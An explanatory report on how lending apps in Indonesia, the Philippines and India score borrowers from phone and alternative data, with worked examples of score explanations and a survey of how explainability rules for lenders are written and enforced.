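# Credit scoring by lending apps in Indonesia, the Philippines and India, and whether explainability rules are enforced

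## Lending apps, their regulators and the meaning of an explainability rule

A lending app is a phone application, run by a lender or a firm acting for it, through which people apply for, receive and repay loans. The loans are small and short-term, and many go to people on whom banks hold no credit record. Lenders instead use alternative data, which is information from outside loan and bank files, such as phone use, utility payments and online purchases. Phone-data scoring is a narrower practice that uses data on the borrower's own phone to estimate the chance of default.

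*Addressing Predatory Lending Apps* (Bansal, 2021) describes complaints about lending apps that reached regulators in Indonesia, the Philippines and India between 2018 and 2020. The apps demanded access to contacts, cameras and social media accounts before processing an application, and some lenders later sent defamatory messages to the relatives of borrowers who fell behind. India is outside Southeast Asia, but it is a useful comparison because it faced the same problem in the same years and responded with different rules.

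Regulators in all three countries have since told lenders to score people fairly and be open about how they do it. An explainability rule is any rule that makes a lender disclose or justify how it reached a score or a credit decision. Checking whether such a rule is enforced is harder than writing one, and depends first on knowing which firm the rule binds.

### One loan from download to repayment

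A woman who runs a food stall and wants to borrow the equivalent of 100 US dollars for four weeks would be asking for an ordinary loan. The World Bank's guidance on digital credit describes loans that a computer approves within seconds, with no human review, no collateral and usually no formal proof of income, for terms of a week to a few months. First loans can be as small as 50 US cents. Tala, which operates in several countries including India and the Philippines, lends between 10 and 1,000 dollars for 21 to 90 days.

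She downloads the app, fills in a form and grants the permissions it requests. Her application then goes to a scoring model. Some lenders build their own models. JULO (2026), a licensed Indonesian lender, advertises a proprietary system that assesses applicants inside its app, credit limits of up to 50 million rupiah (about 2,800 dollars) and terms of up to twelve months. Other lenders buy scores from outside firms. Indonesia's Financial Services Authority, the OJK, keeps a register of these firms, which it calls "alternative credit scorers". The register listed eight in August 2026, and they received 28.32 million score requests in July. That count does not separate lending apps from the scorers' other clients.

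If the score is good enough, money arrives in the borrower's bank account or electronic wallet. The source of the money depends on the country. In India, a bank or non-bank finance company makes the loan. In the Philippines, it is typically a lending or financing company. Indonesian platforms grew out of peer-to-peer lending, in which a platform matches a borrower with funds from other people or institutions, so they arrange loans rather than make them. They still count as licensed lenders in this report because OJK licenses and supervises them.

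Her repayment is due through the app four weeks later. She has pledged no collateral, so the lender relies on other incentives. The World Bank lists the promise of a larger loan next time, and the threat of penalty interest, a bad report to a credit bureau, blacklisting and debt enforcement. If she misses the date, she is contacted by a collector, who may work for the lender or for an agency it hired. The shaming messages go out at this stage.

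A single app can therefore involve up to four firms: the lender, the app's operator, the credit scorer and the debt collector. A borrower with a complaint has to guess which one to contact. The World Bank gives the example of a shopper who uses buy-now-pay-later credit and thinks the shop is the lender, when the loan actually comes from a partner firm.

### Licensed lenders, service providers and unlicensed apps

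A licensed lender is authorised by the national financial regulator and accountable to it for the loan. An outside service provider does not lend, but finds customers, runs the app, scores applicants or collects debts on the lender's behalf. The provider may hold no financial licence, so the regulator often has to oversee it indirectly, by making the lender responsible for its contractors. A lender that buys a score from a provider may receive little more than a number, which leaves it with a duty to explain a score that only the provider understands.

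An app that lends without authority can look just like a licensed one, and the company behind it is not always dishonest. In the Philippines, a company's permission to lend is separate from the registration of its apps, so a properly licensed company can be running an app that it has no permission to run. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed capping each company at five platforms, according to Romero's *Online lenders face tougher SEC rules as registration freeze nears end* (2026). The SEC then reopened registration to new apps after a freeze of nearly five years, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SEC opens door to new lending apps, but under tighter rules* (2026). It stopped taking new submissions again on 29 October but continued to process those already in the queue, according to a Chinese trade report, FintecDaily's *突发！菲律宾暂停受理在线借贷平台OLP登记* (2026).

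Indonesian figures give a rough idea of how many online lenders operate illegally. OJK counted 94 licensed online lenders in its September 2026 statement. Between January and August of that year, a government task force found and stopped 951 illegal ones, bringing the total since 2017 to 12,824. These figures count closures and may include an operator more than once if it returns under a new name, so they don't measure the size of the illegal market. OJK also received 26,729 complaints about illegal online loans in the same eight months, which is another rough indicator.

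Regulators have tried to help borrowers distinguish licensed lenders from unlicensed ones. OJK publishes a list of licensed firms, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has urged people to check which company is behind an app. Bansal doubted that such warnings have much lasting effect, since they leave the investigating to borrowers, many of whom are not equipped for it. Explainability rules have an even narrower reach. They can change how a licensed lender behaves, but an operator that ignores the licensing law is very unlikely to tell borrowers why it refused them.

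### How much the apps lend

Indonesia publishes the clearest figures. Licensed platforms had 98.54 trillion rupiah in outstanding loans in January 2026, 25.52% more than a year earlier, according to OJK's monthly press release, *Penguatan Ketahanan dan Integritas Sektor Jasa Keuangan Mendukung Stabilitas Sistem Keuangan* (2026). By September the total reached 106.48 trillion rupiah, or roughly 6 billion dollars. Saputra (2026) took the rupiah figure from an OJK press conference on 5 November for *Pembiayaan Fintech Lending Tumbuh 17,02% per September 2026, TWP90 Tembus 5,36%*.

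| Month | Outstanding loans (trillion rupiah) | Growth over a year | Share more than 90 days overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 59.64 | 16.67% | 2.93% |
| December 2024 | 77.02 | 29.14% | 2.60% |
| January 2026 | 98.54 | 25.52% | 4.38% |
| July 2026 | 105.63 | 24.76% | 4.32% |
| September 2026 | 106.48 | 17.02% | 5.36% |

Lending has grown by nearly 80% since the end of 2023, though growth slowed sharply after July. The overdue share has now passed 5%, which Saputra gives as the safe limit. Small businesses accounted for 33.41% of lending in June 2026, according to OJK's *Kontribusi Pindar untuk UMKM Semakin Meningkat* (2026).

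In January, the apps' outstanding loans were equal to only a little over 1% of Indonesian bank credit. But that balance understates how many people the apps deal with. A lender that makes one-month loans and relends its balance every month lends twelve times that amount in a year, and makes a credit decision on each loan. The OJK series also leaves out illegal apps, and OJK reports the buy-now-pay-later credit of banks and finance companies separately.

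The Philippine SEC does not appear to publish a comparable total. The nearest substitute comes from CIBI, a private credit reporting agency that draws on the national credit registry. Personal loans and buy-now-pay-later credit grew by 31% a year over two years, and about 14 million first-time borrowers entered the registry, according to Gadgets Magazine's *CIBI Launches Quarterly Consumer Credit Insights Report for Philippine Lenders* (2026). These figures cover more than lending apps. More relevant CIBI data, reported by Quiambao (2026) in *PH digital lenders' bad-loan rate climbs as share of lending grows*, put the bad-loan rate among digital lenders at 8.6% in December 2023 and 11.9% in June 2026, but this rate does not measure how much they lend.

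In India, banks and finance companies hold app loans on their books alongside loans that began at a branch, and ordinary credit statistics do not separate the two. Company figures cannot fill the gap either. Tala, for example, has about six million customers, but they are spread over five countries.

### Who oversees what

Five bodies matter most:

- OJK licenses and supervises Indonesia's online lending platforms, along with its banks and insurers, and registers the firms that sell alternative credit scores.
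- KPPU, Indonesia's competition commission, enforces the law against cartels and other anti-competitive conduct, which can reach an agreement between lenders on interest rates.
- The SEC registers Philippine lending and financing companies and their apps, and polices how they treat borrowers.
- The National Privacy Commission (NPC) enforces the Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012, which governs the personal data that an app collects and what the lender does with them.
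- The RBI, India's central bank, regulates banks and non-bank finance companies, including the loans that they make through other firms' apps.

A single loan can involve both regulators. When a Philippine app copies a borrower's address book and a collector then messages the people in it, the NPC is responsible for the copying and the SEC for the collector's conduct. Bansal saw a related weakness in India, where the RBI and the state governments registered lenders without coordinating, and warned that this could weaken oversight.

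### Four duties to explain

"Explainability" covers several obligations that differ in how much they cost a lender and whom they benefit. The sentences in the table are invented examples of what a compliant lender would write.

| Duty | What the lender must do | What the recipient might read |
|---|---|---|
| Notice duty | Tell applicants that a machine is scoring them or deciding on them | "A computer program will decide on your application. No member of staff will review it." |
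| Data-category duty | Tell applicants what kinds of data the decision takes into account | "We consider your past loans with us, your utility payments and the model of your phone." |
| Reasons duty | Tell an applicant why the lender refused the loan or charged a given price | "We refused your application mainly because you have three other loans open and repaid your last one nine days late." |
| Supervisory explanation duty | Document and justify the model to the lender's own validators and to the regulator | "The attached file lists the model's 62 variables, our grounds for including each, and predicted against actual defaults in every score band." |

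A lender can meet the notice duty and the data-category duty with one standard text shown to everyone. The reasons duty is more demanding because the lender has to work out what drove each applicant's result and explain it in words the applicant can use. If the lender in the example had confused her with someone else, the sentence about three open loans would let her say so. The supervisory explanation duty does not help her directly, because she never sees the file. It helps her only if an inspector reads the file and can follow it.

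The duty to disclose the price of a loan is separate from these, although people often call it transparency too. The World Bank's entry on "lack of transparency" is about hidden and misleading costs. A lender can state its interest rate clearly without explaining why it rejected an applicant.

### Principles and bans

Rules also differ in how much discretion they give lenders. A principle-based rule states an aim and lets the lender decide how to meet it, such as "lenders shall score applicants fairly and transparently". A specific ban forbids a named act, such as "no lending app may read the borrower's contact list". This ban targets contact-list harvesting, in which an app copies the names and numbers stored on a phone.

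An official can check the ban by installing the app on a test phone and seeing what permissions it requests. Checking the principle requires the model, the data behind it and a settled view of what fairness means, and the lender may reasonably disagree about that. But the principle also covers conduct that nobody foresaw, whereas a lender banned from reading the contact list may turn to the call log instead.

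Many rules are only partly easy to check. A duty to give reasons requires a specific act, so an inspector can easily check whether a refusal message contains any. It is much harder to decide whether "your application did not meet our internal criteria" counts as a reason.

### When a rule counts as enforced

A rule is enforced if it is binding, someone checks whether lenders comply, violations are punished, and lenders change what they do. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

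A rule is binding if the regulator can act on a breach. Guidelines and industry codes are often not binding, though they can become so over time. The Fintech Alliance, a Philippine industry body, wrote a code of conduct that most of its members were slow to adopt, as Bansal noted in 2021. The SEC then put parts of the code, including the ban on harassing borrowers, into its own directives.

Inspection depends on monitoring capacity, meaning the staff, skills, data access and legal powers a regulator needs to detect a breach. In August 2026 OJK (2026) announced a regulation on how lending platforms report their transaction data, partly to make supervision more effective. Such data can help an inspector spot borrowers who are piling up loans. They are less useful for enforcing a duty to give reasons, because a refused application produces no loan transaction. An inspector checking refusals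 needs records of the rejected applications.

A penalty shows that an explainability rule is enforced only if it was imposed for breaking that rule, and official statistics often obscure which rule was broken. From January to August 2026, OJK issued 74 written warnings and 43 fines, totalling 8.73 billion rupiah, for consumer-protection breaches involving advertising, debt collectors and transparency. These figures do not show whether any of the firms had failed to explain a score, or whether all the transparency cases concerned prices and terms. A lack of penalties may mean that lenders comply, but it is evidence of compliance only if inspectors have checked.

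Changed conduct is the hardest part to establish, because a lender can quickly rewrite its privacy notice without changing its scoring model. Better evidence would be an app that stops requesting a permission it used to request, or refusal messages that begin to differ between applicants. Even then, the regulator may not have caused the change, since app stores set their own conditions and lenders depend on them to distribute their apps.

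## How a credit score is built from phone data and how it is explained

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to default, based on whether earlier borrowers repaid. Loan officers used to make this judgement themselves. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Alternative Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) contrasts their approach of weighing a borrower's character, capital, collateral, capacity and conditions with a statistical approach based on characteristics associated with past repayment. Lending apps use the statistical approach. How a lender arrives at the estimate determines what it can truthfully tell a refused applicant.

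### From phone records to features

The data used for credit scoring come from several sources. Telephone companies hold records of calls and text messages, and an app can ask for permission to read data on the phone. Scoring firms can also buy records from utilities and online shops.

For *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) worked with a South American telephone company that had moved 7,068 customers from prepaid to postpaid plans, which gave each about 30 dollars of credit a month. The company's records included the time, length and tower location of each call and an identifier for the other person, but no message content or information on top-ups.

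A model cannot use such records directly, because it needs the same list of numbers for everyone. These numbers are called features, and Björkegren and Grissen computed them in three steps:

1. They turned the records into events with attributes, such as a four-minute call late on a Tuesday from a particular tower.
2. They added up each person's events by attribute, which gave totals such as calls per hour of the day or minutes per contact.
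3. They summarised the totals with statistics such as the average, the spread, the trend over time and the strength of any repeating cycle.

This produced about 5,500 features. Many had an intuitive link to repayment. For example, phone use that repeats monthly may point to a salary. The researchers ignored who a person's contacts were because they hesitated to let someone's credit depend on the people they know.

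*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of an Indian app lender from 2016 to 2018. With the applicant's permission, the lender recorded which apps were on the phone, how many contacts, calls and text messages it held, whether it ran iOS or Android, and whether the applicant logged in through Facebook or LinkedIn. For many borrowers it also had call logs, from which the researchers computed how often people missed calls and how many different people they spoke to.

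Text messages can reveal even more. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring firms in Kenya. Kenya is outside this report's three countries, but researchers rarely get to observe such firms at work. Several start-ups reconstructed people's account statements from the text alerts that banks and the mobile-money service M-Pesa send after every transaction. People then had to interpret the transactions. One contractor, hired to label 50,000 messages, suggested adding a category for sports betting.

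Firms differ widely in how many features they claim to use. The Kenyan firms usually aimed for fewer than 20, and one practitioner called boasts about thousands a "PR exercise". OnEMI Technology Solutions' *Red Herring Prospectus* (2026), issued before the company sold shares to the public, reports that its Indian lending app, Kissht, uses more than 7,000 variables, up from about 25 in 2019. Only about 400 of them are key variables in lending decisions. A large count is easy to reach, since income last month, income two months ago and income three months ago make three features. The count still matters for explanation, because a lender with 15 features can show an applicant all of them, while a lender with 400 has to choose which to show.

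### Past defaults as labels

A model learns which features go with default from past cases with known outcomes, called labels. These labels depend on how default is defined. The South American company counted customers as in default once they were 15 days late, and 11% of its customers met that definition. OJK's overdue figures for Indonesia start at 90 days. A model trained on the 15-day definition doesn't distinguish borrowers who forgot to pay from those who are insolvent.

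A new lender has no labels, so the Kenyan firms and banks started with expert scorecards, in which experienced staff assigned points to characteristics they believed mattered. A data scientist described this to Mwesigwa and colleagues as "expert guesswork", and the guesses can be badly wrong. One start-up assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would easily repay tiny loans, but only about 20% of the loans were repaid. According to a member of the firm, these borrowers had loans from five or six lenders and did not care about small penalties.

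Even an established lender has repayment labels only for people it lent to. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay or default, so the lender cannot find out whether the refusal was a mistake. The gap is often very large. In the nine months to December 2025, Kissht approved 11.2% of new applicants, which leaves almost nine in ten with no repayment record on a Kissht loan. If a model wrongly treats a group as risky, the lender refuses people in that group and so doesn't collect the evidence it would need to correct the model.

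A lender can partly remedy this problem by checking with a credit bureau whether refused applicants repaid someone else, or by knowingly lending to some people it would normally refuse. The South American company came close to the second approach when it accepted customers with good, bad and missing credit histories to learn about risk. Agarwal and colleagues instead used the records of approved applicants to predict how refused ones would have behaved. This works only if people with the same data behave the same way whether or not the lender approved them, but the lender may have refused some of them for reasons the data do not show.

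This problem affects the duty to give reasons, because that duty mainly benefits refused applicants, about whom the lender has the least evidence.

### Fitting the model

Logistic regression is the simplest common model. It works with odds, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and takes their natural logarithm. Each feature adds a fixed amount to these log-odds or subtracts one:

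log-odds = starting value + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The fitting program chooses the weights that make the defaults and repayments in the records as likely as possible. A final formula turns the log-odds back into a probability:

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Boosted trees are more flexible. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone is more than three years old. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left, and adds up their outputs. The model can then capture how features interact. For example, irregular top-ups might raise the predicted risk for someone with a new SIM card but have no effect for someone who has kept the same number for ten years. This flexibility also means that no feature has a single weight that the lender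 could report.

Lenders have used tree-based models for some time. *Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring* (2020) cites earlier work that used boosted trees to score underbanked customers after a bank's original model had given them a credit limit of zero. Kissht moved from logistic regression to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and recently adopted transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank still normally used logistic regression.

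The usual measure of a model's accuracy is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had estimated default risks of 40% and 15%, and three who repaid had 30%, 10% and 5%. The defaulter has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Coin-flipping scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The published results for traditional credit scoring that Björkegren and Grissen collected range from 0.50 to 0.79.

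Some firms instead report a Gini index, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. At a discussion organised by Adam, Sarana and colleagues and reported in *Driving Financial Inclusion in Indonesia with Innovative Credit Scoring* (2025), an Indonesian official cited a pilot in which alternative scores reached a Gini of 82%. That is an AUC of 0.91, well above the published range, so it would be useful to know how it was measured.

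AUC depends only on the ranking. If a lender doubled every estimate, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would refuse many more people. To check whether "35%" means 35 defaults in 100, a supervisor has to compare predicted with actual defaults, as in the model file described earlier.

### A worked example

This example uses the food-stall owner who wants to borrow 100 for four weeks. The numbers below are invented, and the model is a logistic regression with only four features.

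| Step | Change in log-odds | Running total | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Irregular top-ups | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| Other loan apps installed | +0.6 | −0.6 | 35.4% |
| Old phone | +0.2 | −0.4 | 40.1% |
| Long-held SIM card | −0.2 | −0.6 | 35.4% |

Her estimated chance of default is 35.4%, about three times that of the average applicant. The steps are realistic in size. In the Indian data, iPhone owners had about half the odds of default of Android users, a difference of 0.7 in log-odds. The log-odds were about 0.4 lower for people who had a banking or investment app.

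Whether a feature helps or hurts an applicant is harder to guess. In the example, other loan apps count against an applicant because they suggest other debts. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the Indian lender was more likely to approve applicants who had other loan apps. A weight describes a pattern in one lender's records, and the same feature can have the opposite effect at another lender.

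### The cut-off and the price

An estimate of 35.4% does not settle whether she gets the loan. The lender also needs a cut-off, and a sensible cut-off depends on what it charges. If she repays, the lender earns its fee. If she defaults, it loses whatever it cannot recover. With p as her chance of default:

expected profit = (1 − p) × fee − p × loss on default

The lender breaks even when this equals zero, which happens at:

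break-even cut-off = fee / (fee + loss on default)

Suppose the lender loses 70 on each defaulted loan of 100, after collecting what it can. With a fee of 30, the cut-off is 30 / (30 + 70), or 30%. If a regulator caps the fee at 9, the cut-off falls to 9 / (9 + 70), or 11.4%.

| | Fee of 30 | Fee of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even cut-off | 30% | 11.4% |
| Average applicant (11.9%) | Approved, expected profit of 18.1 | Refused, expected loss of 0.4 |
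| Food-stall owner (35.4%) | Refused, expected loss of 5.4 | Refused, expected loss of 19.0 |

The lender refuses the food-stall owner at either fee. The average applicant gets a loan only at the higher fee, although nothing about her has changed. The cap makes credit cheaper for people with estimates below 11.4% and denies it to those between 11.4% and 30%. This comparison doesn't show whether losing a loan at a fee of 30 harms them.

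Without a cap, a lender might simply charge riskier people more. It would need a fee of about 38 to break even on the food-stall owner, but a fee that high might make her more likely to default. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats p as fixed. A cap on annual rates restricts the shortest loans most, since an annual rate of 36% earns only about 2.80 on a four-week loan of 100, which puts the cut-off below 4%.

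Debt collection also affects the cut-off in this formula. If the lender recovered another 10 from each defaulter, its loss would fall to 60 and the cut-off at a fee of 9 would rise to 13.0%, so the average applicant would get her loan after all. Harsher collection can therefore make up for a lower fee, so a lender under a price cap has a reason to press defaulters harder.

Real lenders don't follow the break-even rule exactly, because they have running costs and may accept a loss on a first loan to find customers who will come back. Kissht approved 73.5% of repeat applicants, against 11.2% of new ones. Lenders can also offer a smaller loan instead of refusing one. If a Kenyan start-up judged two people able to repay 20,000 shillings, it would offer less to the one whose past behaviour it considered riskier. A rule that required lenders to explain only refusals and prices would not cover that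 decision.

### Refitting on new repayments

After the loan falls due, the lender knows whether she repaid, and that outcome becomes a new label. Lenders refit their models on new cases because borrowers and economic conditions change. A large Kenyan bank updated its models monthly. Kissht feeds in repayment results every month and describes this as "near real-time" learning.

Björkegren and Grissen tested how models perform without refitting by training them on earlier customers and applying them to later ones. The AUC of their logistic regression fell from 0.76 to 0.60, partly because the model had picked up one-off events. When the researchers compared people only with others who had joined in the same week, the AUC was more stable but started lower, at about 0.63. They had only one later period to test on, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

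When a lender refits its scoring model, earlier decisions become harder to explain. The weight on loan apps might be 0.6 in March and 0.3 in June, so to answer a June complaint about a March decision, the lender needs to have kept both the March model and the applicant's March data.

### Reason lists and Shapley values

The simplest explanation is a ranked list of what counted against the applicant. For the food-stall owner, it would read:

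1. Your airtime top-ups are irregular.
2. You have other loan apps on your phone.
3. Your phone is an old model.

The list omits the long-held SIM card because it helped her. With logistic regression, the ranking comes directly from the amount each feature adds to the log-odds. Boosted trees don't produce such amounts, so lenders need another way to divide the result among the features.

Shapley values are a common way to explain a credit score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. In credit scoring, the features take the place of the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between an applicant's estimate and the average applicant's.

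The difficulty is that a feature's effect depends on which others the calculation has already included. If the loan apps come first, they raise the estimate from 11.9% to 19.8%, or by 7.9 points. If they come last, they raise it from 23.1% to 35.4%, or by 12.3 points. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

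Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. v(S) is the model's estimate when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have average values. The second bracket is the amount by which adding feature i to S changes that estimate.

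With four features there are 24 orders, and the results are:

| Feature | Contribution in log-odds | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular top-ups | +0.8 | +13.4 |
| Other loan apps installed | +0.6 | +10.1 |
| Old phone | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Long-held SIM card | −0.2 | −3.3 |
| Total | +1.4 | +23.5 |

The percentage points add up exactly to the gap between 11.9% and 35.4%, which is a large part of the method's appeal. In log-odds, the Shapley values are the amounts from the original sum. The contributions also depend on the baseline, so they would change if the lender compared her with the average approved applicant, even though the model and her data stayed the same. With 400 features, no computer could work through every set of features, so programs use approximations or shortcuts that exploit the structure of decision trees.

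Both methods explain the score, which is only part of the decision. At a fee of 9, for example, the lender refuses the average applicant because it cannot profitably lend to someone of average risk at that price. But her list of reasons would be empty, because she is the baseline and each of her contributions is zero.

Lenders can also build a model that needs less explaining afterwards. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a design that combines an interpretable baseline with a second, more flexible model for what the baseline misses. The design shows how much of each applicant's result came from the second model. If alternative data are used only in the second model, a lender could see when those data dominated a decision.

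### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what change, ideally the smallest possible, would have altered the outcome. With a 30% cut-off, a newer phone would not be enough for the food-stall owner, because it would lower her estimate only to 31.0%. Regular top-ups would lower it to 19.8% and deleting the loan apps would lower it to 23.1%, so either would get her approved.

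The model used the apps as a sign of other debts. Deleting them takes a minute, but she would still owe any money she borrowed through them and would be no better able to repay it. The advice describes the model accurately but is useless as financial advice. Regular top-ups might not help either, unless they came from a steadier income.

Counterfactuals also become less helpful as the cut-off falls. With a cut-off of 11.4%, topping up regularly and deleting the apps would together bring her only to 11.9%, so she would also need a newer phone. A lender could truthfully tell her to make all three changes, but few people would buy a phone to qualify for a four-week loan of 100.

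### What lenders in the three countries disclose

Most public descriptions of app scoring come from firms with something to sell. In a typical example, FinBox, an Indian company that sells scoring technology, lists rent, phone bills, online shopping, property records and device data among the sources that alternative data "could include", though a lender may not use them all. The *Draft Red Herring Prospectus* of Moneyview, an Indian lending app, describes digital platforms' use of mobile data, utility payments "and even social media activity" in its market overview. This passage describes the industry, so it is not evidence of what Moneyview's own model contains.

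In Indonesia, the best evidence concerns the firms that sell scores to lenders. These firms draw on telephone use, utility payments and online purchases, according to an OJK statement reported in Hadi (2025), *How e-commerce transactions, utility bills affect credit scores*. Adam and colleagues held eight group discussions with 36 regulators, lenders, data firms and academics in 2024. They concluded that the scorers rely mainly on online shopping, social media and utility data because licensing and confidentiality rules block access to many other sources. A lender's representative complained of paying the state electricity company 350 rupiah, about two US cents, for each data point. Another participant pointed out that utility records do not always match the person using the service. A tenant whose landlord pays the electricity bill late might get a worse score, and she could contest it only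 if someone told her the bill had counted.

*International Experiences with Innovative Credit Scoring* (Wijaya and Nidhal, 2023) gives a longer list for Indonesia that also includes psychological tests and how people fill in forms. The list comes from a World Bank document on credit scoring in general, so it doesn't show that Indonesian lenders use these methods. JULO's advertising is weak evidence of what goes into its scores.

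Philippine lenders do not appear to have published anything as detailed as Kissht's account. The closest evidence comes from Björkegren and Grissen, who named Tala as an example of the apps that ask for permission to view call history and other behavioural data. They were writing in general terms several years ago, so their description may not fit Tala's current Philippine app.

The documentation is strongest for India. The lender that Agarwal and colleagues studied was CASHe, according to their earlier presentation, *Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennial Generation* (2019). They worked from its application records, so there is little doubt that it collected data on apps, contacts and calls. But those records end in 2018, and India has since restricted what lending apps may read on a phone.

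Kissht's account, from its prospectus, is more recent. It lists employment, education, credit bureau records, bank statements that customers share through licensed intermediaries, spending patterns, behavioural signals and warning signs from the device. A prospectus is better evidence than a website because a company can face legal action for false statements in it, though it is still meant to attract investors. Kissht reports training its models on data from 63.73 million users, but that is its total number of registered users. Only 11.17 million people had become customers, so at most that many could have supplied repayment records from Kissht's own loans.

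The *Red Herring Prospectus* also breaks down why Kissht turned away repeat applicants who had repaid it before. It refused 26.46% of them:

| Stated reason | Share of repeat applicants |
|---|---|
| Model scores | 15.54% |
| Existing debts | 5.97% |
| Device | 2.97% |
| Repayment history with other lenders | 1.32% |
| Bank transactions | 0.45% |
| Location | 0.21% |

Applicants who are told they were refused because of existing debts can check or dispute that reason. But nearly three in five of the refusals are attributed to "model scores", a category that identifies the tool used but not the reason for the refusal. To give those applicants a reason, Kissht would have to break the score down further, with Shapley values or a similar method.

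## Three views of what explainability rules achieve

A regulator could order Kissht to give a fuller reason to the applicants it refused because of "model scores", but people who regulate or study digital lending disagree about how much this would help borrowers. Supporters of broad principles would tell lenders to be fair and understandable, check them more strictly where the risk is greater, and otherwise leave them room to lend to people without a credit history. Critics reply that principles change little unless officials inspect the models and borrowers have rights they can enforce. Others think explanation is the wrong target and would instead ban abusive debt collection, high prices and the collection of some kinds of data.

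### Broad principles scaled to risk

Singapore gave the region an early example in November 2018, when its central bank released principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) to guide financial firms that use AI and data analytics (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles*, 2018). The bank's head, Ravi Menon, said that the regulator and the industry had worked on them together, and called the result "a living document" (Connected to India, *Singapore introduces world's first FEAT principles*).

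The FEAT principles leave firms a lot of discretion. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes two of them in *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*. Under one, automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage any person or group unless the firm can justify those decisions. The other lets firms use personal attributes as inputs if they can justify doing so. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, a page by Gradient Institute, which helped develop methods for applying FEAT, calls these principles "aspirational ethical properties". A consortium of 27 industry players later published a checklist for software developers and a method for assessing fairness, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022).

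The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include Indonesia and the Philippines, also chose principles. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) puts transparency and explainability first among seven principles. The Asian Development Bank explains that transparency here includes disclosing when an AI system is in use. This is close to the notice duty. The guide is voluntary and does not replace any country's laws, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*. In the National Law Review, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs defended guidance as "a healthy balance" for a diverse region where many digital markets are still young.

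A voluntary guide matters only if governments use it, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* acknowledges. Indonesia's own circular on AI ethics is also non-binding, though it refers to obligations under existing law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics frameworks in SEA* (2025).

India has produced a more detailed argument for principles in lending. Eight academics, officials, lawyers and executives wrote the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) after the RBI asked them for a framework for responsible AI in finance. The committee listed FEAT among several foreign examples, but did not present it as the source of its own seven principles. One of these principles, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when all else is equal.

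The committee argued that AI models could use other data to assess people whom banks cannot assess because they have no credit record. But it thought the cost of validating models and satisfying supervisors might deter lenders from trying. This cost is a larger share of a small loan. If a hypothetical lender spends 5 million rupees a year on validating its model and makes 50,000 loans, validation costs 100 rupees per loan, which is 2% of a 5,000-rupee loan but only 0.02% of a 500,000-rupee one.

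The committee therefore recommended lighter compliance for AI lending aimed at financial inclusion, and gave loans under 100,000 rupees (just over 1,000 dollars) as an example. It cited as precedent a basic Indian bank account with simplified identity checks. Lenders would still have to treat borrowers fairly and explain decisions well enough to rule out discrimination, and regulators would still guard against predatory lending and hidden charges.

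The committee also proposed a graded response to mistakes. A lender would always compensate customers for losses. But if it had followed safeguards such as audits and incident reporting, it would get a chance to fix a first failure rather than automatically face full supervisory action. Lenders that committed repeated breaches or were grossly negligent would not get this leniency. The committee feared that punishing every error would lead developers to restrict their models too much.

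This reasoning is plausible, but the committee did not measure how much compliance costs deter lending. Firms in the RBI's surveys named legal uncertainty, high costs and a shortage of skilled staff as obstacles, and 85% of respondents to one survey wanted a regulatory framework. The surveys support clear guidance, but they do not show that lighter checks would bring in more borrowers.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the committee's own risk classes. The committee classified credit underwriting as high-risk and recommended independent audits for high-risk uses. A 5,000-rupee app loan would therefore qualify for stricter checks because a model decides who gets credit, but also for lighter checks because the loan is small. The recommendations do not specify which should prevail.

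Supporters of principles-based regulation can also favour explanation. In *Winning in the AI Era*, an August 2026 speech to bankers, RBI governor Malhotra (2026) defended "a principles-based, proportionate approach over a rigid, prescriptive one", arguing that a large bank with its own models faces different risks from a small bank using a vendor's product. But he also said that when an AI system recommends refusing credit to a small business, the borrower and the regulator are both "entitled to know why". He urged banks to build the capacity to explain such decisions and to secure a right to explanation from their vendors.

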